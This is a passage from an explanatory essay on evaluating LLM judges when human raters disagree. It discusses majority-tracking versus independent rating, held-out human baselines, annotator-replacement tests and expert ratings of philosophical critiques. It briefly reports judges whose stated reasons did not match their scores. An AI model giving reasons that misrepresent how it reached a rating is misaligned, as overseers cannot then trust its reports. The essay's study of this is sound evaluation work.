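So the argument from new information supports a judge that differs from the rest of the panel, and that judge may not be an LLM. A person who knows the dialect, or a search of the thread for context, could add more than another LLM would. *JuryProbe* (2026) applies this idea to fact-checking. When a panel of LLMs approves a claim but its members seem likely to share a blind spot, the method sends the claim to be checked against evidence.

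### When the majority misapplies the rubric

A second argument for an independent rater concerns tasks where a written rule sets the standard and raters only apply it. If most of them misapply the rule in the same way, the majority label is wrong, and a judge that matches it will be wrong too.

The site in the earlier example decided that harsh criticism is not toxic unless it also insults the person. Twelve of 20 raters might still call the blunt political reply toxic, although it contains no insult. A judge trained on their votes would then learn to remove blunt criticism, and the site would no longer follow its published rule.

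Standard validation, which scores a judge by its agreement with the majority of human raters, can rank a more accurate judge below a less accurate one. Suppose the majority misapplies the rule on 100 of 1,000 comments, and an independent judge misapplies it on 80, including 30 that the majority also gets wrong. The judge disagrees with the majority on 120 comments, which are the 70 where only the majority is wrong and the 50 where only the judge is wrong. It therefore scores 88%, while a perfect copy of the majority scores 100%, even though the independent judge is right on 92% of the comments and the copy on 90%.

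However, the majority's mistakes justify independent rating only if the judge makes fewer. If individual raters are right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority of five is right about 84% of the time. A judge that is right 80% of the time is then more accurate than any single rater but less accurate than the majority. The evaluator can't find out whether the judge or the majority is more accurate by asking the judge, so someone has to settle a sample of the disputed items another way, for example by asking whoever wrote the rule.

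### Whose standard fills the gaps?

Even a carefully written rule leaves some cases open, and an LLM judge may decide them by a leaning it acquired in training. The objection is that "independent" rating then replaces the public's standard with the developer's on every site that uses the model.

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) looked for such leanings using questions that divide people, from moral dilemmas to "Are there parallel universes?" Five models answered the questions directly and could answer that the matter was debatable. They also judged pairs of short answers that argued for opposite sides, and could declare a tie.

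The models were much less neutral as judges. GPT-4o gave a neutral answer to 97% of questions about taste but declared a tie in only 22% of the comparisons. On unsolved questions, its neutrality fell from 80% to 2%. Radharapu and colleagues also report that the judges often preferred to save more lives in moral dilemmas and tended to say "no" in scientific debates with mixed evidence.

These five models are well out of date, and the experiment doesn't fully separate a judge's agreement with a position from its preference for how the position is written. The prompt asked which answer was more helpful, accurate and detailed, so a judge could prefer the better essay without agreeing with it. Radharapu and colleagues found that judges gave a lot of weight to reasoning and presentation. The neutral answers also depended partly on the format, since GPT-4o was neutral on only 31% of the unsolved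 questions when the prompt didn't offer that option. Even so, an evaluator can't assume that a model that sounds balanced in conversation will be balanced as a judge.

A study of the Thai bar examination shows the same problem with a much more precise rubric. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 LLMs graded 15 essay answers from 0 to 10. Each grader received the question, the official grading regulation, a model answer and the candidate's essay. The examiners agreed well on 12 of the answers. They didn't on the other three, where the candidate had reached the right conclusion but left out the decisive section of the law. The regulation awards a correct conclusion 0 or 1 if the reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if it is good, but doesn't specify which applies when that section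 is missing.

| Grader | First contested answer | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Examiner B | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Examiner C | 8 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Of the 26 LLMs, 22 averaged at least 5 on these answers, which put them in or near the range of Examiners B and C. Three averaged between 3 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to Examiner A's scores, on two answers out of three. Larger and more expensive models were no more likely to grade strictly.

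None of the LLMs had seen the examiners' grades, so they weren't copying the majority, yet nearly all sided with it or fell between the two sides. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that choosing a judge by its agreement with the examiners would reinforce this tendency, because a judge that read the regulation as Examiner A did would score badly. But they didn't choose their own 26 models that way, so selection can't explain the pattern in their panel.

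The evidence is limited to three answers to one question, with a single examiner in the minority. If a third of all examiners shared A's reading, the chance that 26 graders drawn at random would all miss it is about 1 in 38,000. If only 10% did, the chance would be 6%. The study's data can't distinguish between these two cases.

Models from many developers leaned the same way, so what filled the gap may be closer to a common reading that they all absorbed from similar text than to "the developer's standard." On other tasks, models from different developers do differ. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed on 22% of verdicts, and the three judges tested differed mostly in that some were consistently stricter than others. An operator who switches from one of these judges to another therefore changes the standard, even if the rubric stays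 the same.

The objection also applies to a majority-tracking judge, which fills the same gaps with the leanings of whoever the developer recruited, though those leanings at least belong to identifiable people. A defender of independent rating can best respond by proposing to make the rule more specific. The Bar Council could decide how much a missing section lowers the rating, and a judge could then apply that decision. Where the rule's author can't or won't decide, the judge should report that both ratings are reasonable and leave the choice to someone with the authority to make it.

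### Reasons that people can check

A third argument is that a moderator can check an independent judge's reasons. The judge might explain that a comment calls another user a liar and that the definition of toxicity covers disrespect. The moderator can look for the word "liar" and decide whether the definition applies. If either step is wrong, the moderator knows what to fix. A forecast that 62% of people would say "toxic" can be tested by asking people, but if it is wrong, the number doesn't show why.

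Separate reasons can also show where two raters disagree. *JudgeProfile* (2026) collected pairs of responses on which 21 LLM judges disagreed about the overall winner. The judges gave the same overall verdict only 49.8% of the time, but agreed on 84.3% of judgments about individual attributes, such as harmfulness. Seven human raters judged 21 disputed pairs and agreed on 57.6% of overall verdicts and 92.8% of attribute judgments. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how to weigh the attributes, which a rubric can settle. But when judges chose different winners, they agreed only 64.2% of the time on which response was more factually accurate, and changing the weights cannot resolve that disagreement.

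The objection is that the reasons a judge states may not be the ones that produced its rating. In the Thai study, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote coherent legal analyses of all 15 answers but gave every answer either 3.5 or 7.5, so its scores could not reflect the finer distinctions in its analyses. In the same study, GPT-5.4 Mini repeatedly wrote that a candidate's reasoning was wrong or incomplete, then placed the answer in the tier for good reasoning.

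A reader could catch GPT-5.4 Mini's mistake only because the model had given reasons, so the example also partly supports the argument. The case of the missing section is less encouraging, because all three leading LLMs noticed the omission in each contested answer but disagreed about how much it should count.

Asking for reasons can also weaken the first argument. When Kohli told the nine judges to reason step by step, the correlation between their errors rose from 0.391 to 0.456, and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%.

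A majority-tracking judge can also explain its ratings. Its explanation could be that most readers will take "brilliant work, as always" as praise because they won't open the thread. This claim can be checked, and it would help a site that wants to know how people will react, but a commenter couldn't learn from it whether the remark broke the rule.

### Should a rater move toward equals who disagree?

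The independent rater described so far ignores what other people think, which many philosophers would call unreasonable. In their standard example, from David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other gets $45. Conciliationists hold that both friends should become much less confident in their answers, because, setting aside their own calculations, neither has any reason to expect the mistake to be the other's. On the strictest version of this view, they should think the two answers equally likely.

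Applied to ratings, this can require a judge to reverse its own label. Suppose a comment has a correct label, and 20 people and an LLM judge are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors. The judge labels the comment "not toxic" and is then shown that the people split 12 to 8 for "toxic". With the judge's own vote included, the count is 12 to 9. Each extra vote multiplies the odds by 0.7 / 0.3, so if both labels were equally likely at the outset, the odds are now (0.7 / 0.3)³, or about 13 to 1, in favor of "toxic", and the judge should change its label.

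The result depends heavily on whether the raters' errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, the 20 votes count as 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 4.2, independent votes. The majority's lead of four votes then shrinks to roughly 0.8 of a vote, slightly less than the weight of the judge's own opinion. The judge could reasonably stay with "not toxic", though with almost no confidence.

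Defenders of steadfast views deny that people must always change their view when an equal disagrees. Thomas Kelly argued that what a person should believe depends on what the evidence supports. If one friend divided the bill correctly and got $43 while the other made a mistake, the first had good reason to believe $43 all along, and treating both answers alike ignores the difference between good and bad reasoning. Steadfast philosophers also point out that equals disagree about conciliationism, so its supporters should apparently become less sure of it.

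The problem with the steadfast reply is that the friend who made the mistake feels just as sure of having reasoned well. Conciliationists therefore want people to judge one another's reliability without relying on the disputed reasoning. Most allow exceptions for absurd answers. If the second friend had said $450, more than the whole bill, the first could reasonably conclude that something had gone wrong. A judge could conclude the same if 12 raters labeled "Thanks, that helped" as toxic.

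How far an LLM judge should move toward the raters' view depends largely on whether they are its equals on the item. It may know the rubric better than they do but understand the local slang less well. Both positions also assume that the raters disagree about a question with a correct answer. If two people apply different standards of rudeness and neither is mistaken, learning about the other's view gives neither a reason to change their rating. Conciliation lowers a rater's confidence, but only sometimes by enough to change the rating, so it isn't the same as adopting the majority label.

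### Rate first, reconcile later

Evaluators can largely avoid the dispute by having raters commit to an answer before they see anyone else's. Even a conciliationist should want this, because votes are strong evidence only if people reached them separately. If three raters are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right about 78% of the time when they answer separately, but only 70% when the second and third defer to the first. This is one reason to tell even expert raters not to defer to one another.

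In an experiment by Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), 144 people answered factual questions, and some could revise their estimates after seeing either the average or all of the other answers. According to Giberson in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, the estimates became less diverse, but their average became no more accurate. People also grew more confident as their answers converged.

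Individuals can still benefit. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six estimated a proportion and then revised their answers over two more rounds. Their median error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then to 9.8 on a scale from 0 to 100.

The two findings are compatible, as a small example shows. Four people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100:

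| | Estimates | Average | Average individual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70, 90, 110, 150 | 105 | 25 |
| After everyone moves halfway to the average | 87.5, 97.5, 107.5, 127.5 | 105 | 12.5 |

Each person's estimate is now closer to the average, and the typical error has halved, but the group's average hasn't changed. Anyone who sees only the second row would think the group's first estimates were twice as close together as they were. Keeping those estimates preserves a record of the disagreement, though the revised ones may still be better guides for the individuals who have to act on them.

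Social influence can also improve the group's average, as Almaatouq and colleagues note. But all of this research concerns quantities with a true value, so it shows less about comments whose raters hold different standards. The case for recording first ratings is stronger for such comments, because converging votes would hide a real difference of opinion.

This procedure takes little effort with an LLM judge. The judge rates the comment and gives its reasons, and the evaluator saves the answer before showing the judge the human ratings. Suppose the judge has said "not toxic" because the comment is blunt but contains no insult. If the 12 of 20 raters who said "toxic" point out a coded slur, even steadfast philosophers would want the judge to reconsider. If they say only that the tone is harsh, the judge's reasons already cover that, and it can report both its own "not toxic" and the 12-to-8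 vote. Whoever runs the site can then decide how much harshness to allow.

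## Testing a judge when the human raters disagree

Evaluators often compare a judge's agreement with the pooled label to people's agreement with one another. This comparison unfairly favors the judge, because a pooled label is easier to match than another person's rating. A higher score for the judge therefore doesn't show that it is better than a person.

On the comment that 12 of 20 raters called toxic, a judge that tracks the majority always matches the pooled label, so it scores 1. A randomly chosen rater matches that label with probability 0.6, and two randomly chosen raters match each other with probability 0.49. The usual comparison therefore sets the judge's score of 1 against the raters' 0.49 agreement with each other, although a rater compared with the pooled label, as the judge is, would score 0.6.

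A judge that answers exactly like one more rater from the same group also scores 0.6 against the pooled label, so it appears to beat people by 11 percentage points, although it is no better than they are.

This can reverse a result in practice. In the study of Indian languages by Mukherjee and colleagues, judges agreed with individual people on task quality a little less than people agreed with one another. But a judge's average correlation with the mean of all three people was 0.52, higher than the 0.47 between two people, which would have put the judge ahead. The lead disappeared when the judge and one held-out person were each compared with the average of the other two people, although the best of the five judges still did slightly better than the held-out person.

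### Sorting items by human agreement

A single overall score can also hide a judge's failures on easy items. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, sorted items by the share of people who chose the most common label. In one test, Claude 3 Sonnet, now an old model, decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Five people had labeled each pair.

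| People who chose the majority label | Share of items | Alpha among people | Alpha between judge and majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 5 of 5 | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 4 of 5 | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| 3 of 5 or fewer | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the judge seemed to agree with the majority about as well as people agreed with one another. But on the pairs where all five people agreed, its agreement was well below theirs, and its apparent lead came entirely from the pairs where people disagreed. Elangovan and colleagues argue that a judge that really approximated the majority would have scored close to 1 on the unanimous pairs.

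Much of the judge's lead on contested pairs comes from the choice of target. On the most contested pairs, the judge matched the majority label 61% of the time, and the average person matched it 60%, counting that person's own vote as part of the majority. Their scores look very different in the last row of the table only because alpha measures how well people agree with one another rather than with the majority label.

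Even random labels can look good on contested items. Suppose two people give a comment opposite labels. A random label always matches one of the two, while they never match each other. In a simulation, Elangovan and colleagues found that when many items were contested, random labels could appear to correlate better with people than people did with one another. The random labels looked worse as the share of clear items grew.

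### The held-out human baseline

A fairer comparison tests human raters against the same kind of target as the judge. The evaluator holds out one rater, pools the other raters' ratings and checks how often the held-out rater agrees with the pooled ratings, then repeats this for every rater. The average agreement rate is the held-out human baseline.

For the example comment, holding out someone who said "toxic" leaves a vote of 11 to 8, and that person matches the majority. Holding out someone who said "not toxic" leaves 12 to 7, and that person doesn't. The baseline is therefore 12 / 20, or 0.6. A judge that answers like a random rater also scores 0.6, so it no longer looks better than a person. The majority-tracking judge still scores 1. Its lead reflects a real ability to predict the majority better than a typical person's rating does, but doesn't show that the judge understands toxicity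 better.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* applied this baseline to three software-engineering benchmarks, using the judge that each original study had reported as best.

| Benchmark | Items | Raters per item | Judge | Contested items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of code | 1,163 | 3 | GPT-4-turbo | 3–12% |
| Commit messages | 400 | 6 | GPT-4 | 45–50% |
| Readability of code | 124 | 9 | Mistral Large | 7% |

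A commit message is the note a programmer attaches to a change in the code. The ranges in the last column cover different qualities and programming languages. The definition of "contested" varied by task. A summary counted as contested if all three raters gave it different scores, a commit message if its scores were at least two points apart, and a piece of code if fewer than a third of raters chose the median. So the shares don't show which task divided people most. Another 29% to 60% of items had only partial agreement.

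The next table shows some of the results for all items, again measured by alpha:

| Quality rated | People with one another | Held-out person with the others' median | Judge with the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of summaries, Java | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Content of summaries, Python | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Commit message says what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Commit message says why | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
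| Readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

In the last two rows, the usual comparison would put the judge ahead of people, but the held-out baseline puts it behind. The judge fell below this baseline in all nine comparisons in the paper, although the gap for readability could be due to chance.

Newer models did not close the gap. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each agreed with the pooled labels better than the original judge did in at most four of the nine comparisons. Claude Opus 4.8 did better than GPT-4 on whether a commit message describes what changed (an alpha of 0.54 against 0.41), but worse on whether it explains why (0.60 against 0.75). The newer models used prompts that the original studies had chosen for older models, so better prompts might raise their scores.

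### When the choice of items creates a lead

The held-out baseline can still mislead an evaluator who looks only at contested items. Suppose four people rate each comment, and the evaluator selects the comments with a 2-to-2 split. Whichever person the evaluator holds out, the other three vote 2 to 1 against that person, so the baseline is 0%. Whichever rating the judge gives, it matches the remaining majority for two of the four held-out people, so it scores 50%, as random guessing would. The people score lower because the evaluator selected comments on which they disagreed, without regard to the judge's rating.

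*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* found a lead of this kind on contested summaries of code. For content, GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the pooled label was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while the held-out baseline was close to zero. The judge seemed to beat people by 0.43 in both languages.

To check this lead, the researchers used one of the three raters as the judge and counted a summary as contested if the other two disagreed. The human judge beat the baseline by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. On the same summaries, with the same two raters as the reference, GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 for Java and 0.30 for Python. Selecting items by disagreement can therefore give even an ordinary rater a lead as large as GPT-4-turbo's.

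With six raters per item, evaluators can use three to determine which items are contested and the other three to supply the pooled label and the baseline. The researchers averaged the results over all 20 ways of dividing the six. On contested commit messages, GPT-4 had seemed to beat people by 0.24 at judging whether a message gives the reason for the code change. The lead fell to 0.06 with the held-out baseline and to 0.03 with separate groups of raters. GPT-4 also agreed with individual raters slightly better than they agreed with one another, by 0.07, but that comparison doesn't correct for the selection of items.

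For evaluators who need a single score, the paper proposes Human-Ceiling Agreement. A judge scores 0 if it agrees with people only as much as random ratings would, and 1 if it agrees with them as much as they agree with one another. An item gets more weight the more people's agreement with one another exceeds their agreement with random ratings. Suppose 8% of all ratings in a collection are "toxic". A comment that everyone calls toxic gets a weight of 0.92, the comment with the 12-to-8 split gets 0.08, and one with a 10-to-10 split gets 0. The score can help an evaluator rank judges on clear items, but a judge's ratings of contested items hardly affect it.

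### Can a judge replace a person?

Other tests give a yes-or-no answer to whether an LLM can replace a human rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) holds out each rater in turn and compares both the judge and that rater with the remaining raters. For categories such as "toxic", each one's score on an item is the share of the remaining raters who gave the same answer.

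A judge that labels the example comment "toxic" ties with each of the 12 people who chose the same label. It beats each of the other 8, because it matches 12 of the 19 remaining raters while the held-out person matches 7. A judge that labels the comment "not toxic" ties with 8 people and loses to 12.

The evaluator calculates the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the held-out person, and the share on which that person does at least as well as the judge. The judge wins against the person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin, which reflects the lower cost of using a model. According to Omar and colleagues, the margin is 0.20 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.10 for crowd workers. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

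The test needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. Calderon and colleagues tried it with six LLMs, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of what current judges can do.

#### The Statistical Turing Test

Another approach tests whether a judge can take a person's place in a group of raters without changing how much the group agrees. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, call this a Statistical Turing Test. They replace one person at a time with the judge, recompute alpha and average the results. The judge passes if this average is neither too far above nor too far below the human group's alpha. To set the margin, they measure how much alpha differs between two groups of people who rated the same items,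 and multiply the difference by a fraction that the evaluator chooses.

GPT-4o mini was tested on how much people liked 100 films and how truthful people found 100 political statements. It passed on the films, where alpha was 0.199 whether or not the model was included among the raters. Because its prompt was to answer as "an average movie watcher", the film test was closer to a test of predicting a typical rating than of independent judgment.

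On the statements, alpha was 0.098 for people alone and 0.100 when the model replaced one of them, yet the model failed the equivalence test. Failing means that the data can't rule out a difference larger than the margin, not that the judge differs from people. When He and colleagues used random labels in place of the model's, alpha fell only to 0.090, because replacing one of 43 people has little effect on the group's agreement.

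#### AltRA-Test

Both of those tests need the same people to rate many of the same items, which crowd workers often don't do. Omar and colleagues designed AltRA-Test for datasets where different people rate different items. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats, until it is as large as the original set.
2. Draw k human ratings for each item, usually three, and compute their agreement R over the whole sample.
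3. Replace one human rating per item with the judge's and compute agreement again.
4. Check whether agreement has fallen by less than the margin.

The margin is

allowed loss = c × (k_c / k) × (1 − R)

where c is the largest proportional increase in disagreement that the evaluator will accept, and k_c is the panel size for which the evaluator chose c. If c is 0.1, the two panel sizes are equal and people's agreement is 0.4, the allowed loss is 0.1 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Agreement may therefore fall from 0.40 to 0.34. The factor k_c / k adjusts for the smaller effect of one rating in a larger panel. In a panel of three, each rating belongs to two of the three possible pairs, but in a panel of six, it belongs to only 5 of 15. If k_c is 3 and k is 6, the allowed loss in this example is 0.03.

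Omar and colleagues repeated the procedure 300 times for each judge and dataset. A judge passed if the loss stayed within the margin in at least about 95% of the repetitions. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. When each judge used its best prompt, they passed in 95 of the 201. Some of that increase may be luck, because a judge had up to five chances to pass on the same items.

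Whether a judge passed depended more on the dataset than on the model. All 11 text judges passed when predicting the star rating expressed in a restaurant review. None passed when rating the intensity of loneliness in a text, although human raters agreed on that task with an alpha of 0.90. High human agreement therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge can join the panel, and it makes the allowed loss small (0.01 in this case).

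Very low agreement causes the opposite problem. In simulations, a judge that gave random labels never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but passed in 62% to 92% of trials when it was below 0.05. At that level the human ratings were nearly random, so replacing one with a random label did little harm. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. In the Statistical Turing Test, agreement was far below 0.2 for the political statements and about 0.2 for the films.

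Whether a judge passes can also depend on the test. Omar and colleagues compared AltRA-Test with the Alternative Annotator Test in 94 cases, and the two gave the same result in 68. On a dataset about irony, 9 of 11 judges passed AltRA-Test, but none passed the Alternative Annotator Test. In simulations, AltRA-Test was better at accepting judges that made fewer errors than people and rejecting those that made more. But most of those simulations gave every item one correct label, so they don't show which test is better when several ratings are reasonable.

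### Which aim each test favors

None of these tests requires a judge to follow the majority, but the majority label is the answer that matches the most people. Suppose a panel of three contains two people drawn at random from the 20 who rated the example comment, plus a third rater. The average agreement between pairs depends on who the third rater is:

| Third rater | Average agreement between pairs |
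|---|---|
| Another person | 49% |
| A judge that says "toxic" | 56% |
| A judge that says "not toxic" | 43% |

AltRA-Test and the Alternative Annotator Test are non-inferiority tests, which check only that a judge is not much worse than a person. A judge that raises agreement passes these tests, so a judge that follows the majority has the best chance of passing. The Statistical Turing Test is an equivalence test and rejects a judge that raises agreement by more than the margin, so it suits a judge that varies as much as people do.

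An independent rater can pass the non-inferiority tests only if it sides with the majority often enough. The earlier judge applied a rubric to 100 comments, all with a 60-to-40 split, and reached the majority's answer on 70. If a person sides with the majority on 60, and the judge's choices are unrelated to the person's, the judge does at least as well as the person on 82% of comments, and the person does at least as well as the judge on 72%. The judge therefore wins easily under the Alternative Annotator Test. If it had reached the majority's answer on only 50 comments, the figures would be 70% and 80%, and it would not win with a margin of 0.10.

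An equivalence test is the better choice for researchers who want to preserve disagreement, but it needs more data. In simulations, Omar and colleagues tried their equivalence variant of AltRA-Test with a slightly larger margin. A judge that was exactly as error-prone as people passed only 36% of the time with 200 items and 52% with 300.

Equivalence in overall agreement also doesn't show that a judge captures people's perspectives. If many comments had a 12-to-8 split and a judge labeled each one "toxic" or "not toxic" by flipping a coin, its average agreement would be about 50% by the figures in the table, almost the same as in a panel of three people.

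#### Testing each group separately

A test that pools all the raters can miss a judge's failure to represent a minority of them. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of raters. When the larger group dominated, a judge that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if it made fewer errors than the human raters did. A judge that followed the larger group could pass even if it made somewhat more errors than they did. This difference disappeared as the groups approached equal size.

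If the dataset records which group each rater belongs to, an evaluator can run AltRA-Test within each group and require the judge to pass in all of them. Omar and colleagues tried this on the safety of chatbot conversations. They divided 123 raters into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed with the whole pool, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed among Latinx raters and in two other groups.

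These failures were narrow, and testing a judge on 13 groups gives it more chances to fail by bad luck. The Latinx group also had the highest internal agreement, at 0.25, so the test allowed the smallest loss there. In 8 of the 13 groups, agreement was below the 0.2 that Omar and colleagues recommend, so passing in one of those groups is weak evidence that a judge shares the group's view. The results are a good reason to collect more ratings from Latinx raters, but they don't establish how well any of the models represents those raters.

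A judge that gives each comment a single rating sometimes cannot pass in every group. All 10 younger raters called Comment B from the earlier example toxic, but only 2 of the 10 older raters did. If most comments in a collection divided people this way, a judge that sided with the younger raters would fail among the older ones, and vice versa. The judge would have to give a separate rating for each group, or the operator would have to decide which group's view should count.

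### When the dissenting judge is right

No test of agreement can show that a judge is right to disagree with most raters. Suppose a judge sides with the 8 people who called the example comment "not toxic" against the 12 who called it "toxic". The judge is wrong if the comment contains a coded slur that the 12 recognized and the judge missed, but right if it quotes a song that only the judge and the 8 recognized. The votes are the same in both cases, so every measure of agreement gives the judge the same score.

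A judge can even benefit from making the same mistakes as people. In one of Omar and colleagues' simulations, people who made an error tended to choose the same wrong label. A judge that was more accurate than the people passed AltRA-Test 100% of the time if its errors followed the same pattern, and 91% of the time if they didn't.

Agreement is a better guide to accuracy when people are usually right. Omar and colleagues checked this on small photographs with known answers, where the average person was 94% accurate. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. Most contested comments have no such answer key.

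If the task has a written rule, the evaluator can ask its author to settle a random sample of the disputed items, without knowing which label came from the judge. Suppose the judge and the majority disagree on many comments, and the author decides 40 of them, siding with the judge on 26. That is 65%, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the judge is probably right more often than the majority on the disputed comments, but the evidence is weak. The author should also be allowed to accept both labels, because otherwise every borderline comment will count as a mistake by either the judge or the majority.

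## A worked case: experts and models rating philosophical arguments

Philosophical arguments have no answer key, and experts have disagreed about many of the conclusions for centuries. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well language models judge such arguments by comparing the models' ratings with those of experts. The experts rated 951 critiques of positions in ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the critiques, and five other people each rated between 25 and 211.

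### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

The project's premise is that people can often agree on how good an argument is even if they disagree about its conclusion. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most total well-being. Bob could object that it gives counterintuitive answers when killing one person would save several, or that it breaks down when the amounts of well-being are infinite. Supporters and opponents of utilitarianism can agree that the first objection is more central and the second is harder to dispute. They can also agree that the second hardly matters if Alice was discussing only finite cases.

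One item in the dataset shows how this works. The position claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". That is a mistake, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes and could be true even if nobody ought to do anything. Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. According to another critique, the hidden "ought" is in the second premise, since her beliefs can't all be true unless Bertie really ought to marry Madeline. The same experts gave it 0.95, 1 and 1. The experts could see which critique was right without agreeing on whether moral facts exist. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, repeated the first critique's mistake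 and rated that critique 0.9.

For some items, raters have to take a side on the conclusion, such as when a position simply assumes that God exists and a critique denies it. Cooper and colleagues found that such cases caused much less disagreement than differences in how people interpreted the texts.

### Seven dimensions and one product

The experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

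| Dimension | Meaning of a rating of 1 |
|---|---|
| Centrality | The position collapses if the claims under attack are false |
| Strength | The critique completely refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | Everything the critique says is true |
| Clarity | A careful reader can tell what the critique is arguing |
| Dead weight | Nothing in the critique contributes to an argument |
| Single issue | The critique makes only one independent point |
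| Overall | The critique refutes the position and has no serious flaws |

The rubric illustrates how to rate centrality with a position in which X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and Z follows from either one. Z therefore has a 75% chance of being true. Refuting X would lower that to 50%, a reduction of one third, so a critique of X has a centrality of about 1/3.

Centrality and strength are often hard to separate. Suppose a critic argues that a voting system fails an extremely important criterion. The critic proves that the system fails it, but the criterion turns out to be unimportant. A rater who takes the target to be "the system fails an important criterion" might give a centrality of 1 and a strength of 0.1. Another who takes it to be just "the system fails this criterion" might give a centrality of 0.1 and a strength of 1. Both raters think the critique refutes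 a tenth of the position, and the product of centrality and strength is 0.1 in both cases.

Two raters scored the centrality and strength of a critique of approval voting differently, but the products of their scores were nearly the same. Cooper rated centrality 0.50 and strength 0.67, for a product of 0.34, while the other rater gave 0.34 and 0.94, for a product of 0.32. Both gave an overall rating of 0.35. Cooper and colleagues therefore use only the products to compare people with each other and with models.

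Their main measure of distance between two sets of ratings is a weighted sum of absolute differences:

distance = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

Each term is the difference between the two ratings on that dimension. If the reference rater rates a critique's clarity below 0.5, only the overall and clarity ratings count, each with half the weight, because someone who can't understand a critique can't reliably rate its strength.

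### Where the rubric mixes two aims

Most of the rubric calls for independent rating. For example, a critique of dualism, the view that the mind is not physical, gets a strength rating of 0 if it says only that most philosophers think dualism is false. It can still get a high correctness rating if most philosophers do think so. The strength rating is 0 even though the opinion of many experts could count as evidence, because those experts presumably have arguments for their opinion, and the dataset is meant to measure whether a critique gives any.

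Raters have to consider other people's opinions when a critique claims that something is intuitive. They rate the critique's correctness by combining their own intuition with a guess at what "the average human" would find intuitive.

The two rules are compatible because people's reactions determine how intuitive a claim is, but not whether dualism is true. But under the second rule, raters must combine their own intuition and their estimate of other people's into one number, and the rubric doesn't say how much weight to give each. A rater who finds a claim highly intuitive, at 0.9, but guesses that only 30% of people would agree could justify any rating from 0.3 to 0.9.

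### A critique that split the raters

One position in the dataset is that lacking money doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can restrict freedom. The critique compares two people. One was born without legs, and the government removed both of the other's legs soon after birth. Since both people have lived with the same limitation for almost their entire lives, it is unintuitive, according to the critique, to call only the second unfree to walk.

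Four experts all gave the critique a centrality of 1, but they disagreed about whether it succeeds:

| Rater | Strength | Correctness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emery Cooper | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Alexander Kastner | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Caspar Oesterheld | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

Kastner and Cooper gave the same ratings for clarity, dead weight and single issue, so the distance between them is

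0.5 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.56 = 0.31

The distance between Kastner's and Nguyen's ratings is only 0.002. A model that gave exactly Kastner's ratings would therefore do almost perfectly against Nguyen but very badly against Cooper.

Cooper and colleagues attribute the split to how compelling people found the example. The ratings don't show whether the four raters had different intuitions or made different guesses about other people's. A survey could settle a disagreement about other people's intuitions, but not a difference in the raters' own. Asking raters for two numbers, one for their own intuition and one for their guess about other people's, would distinguish the two cases.

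### Discussion as a third procedure

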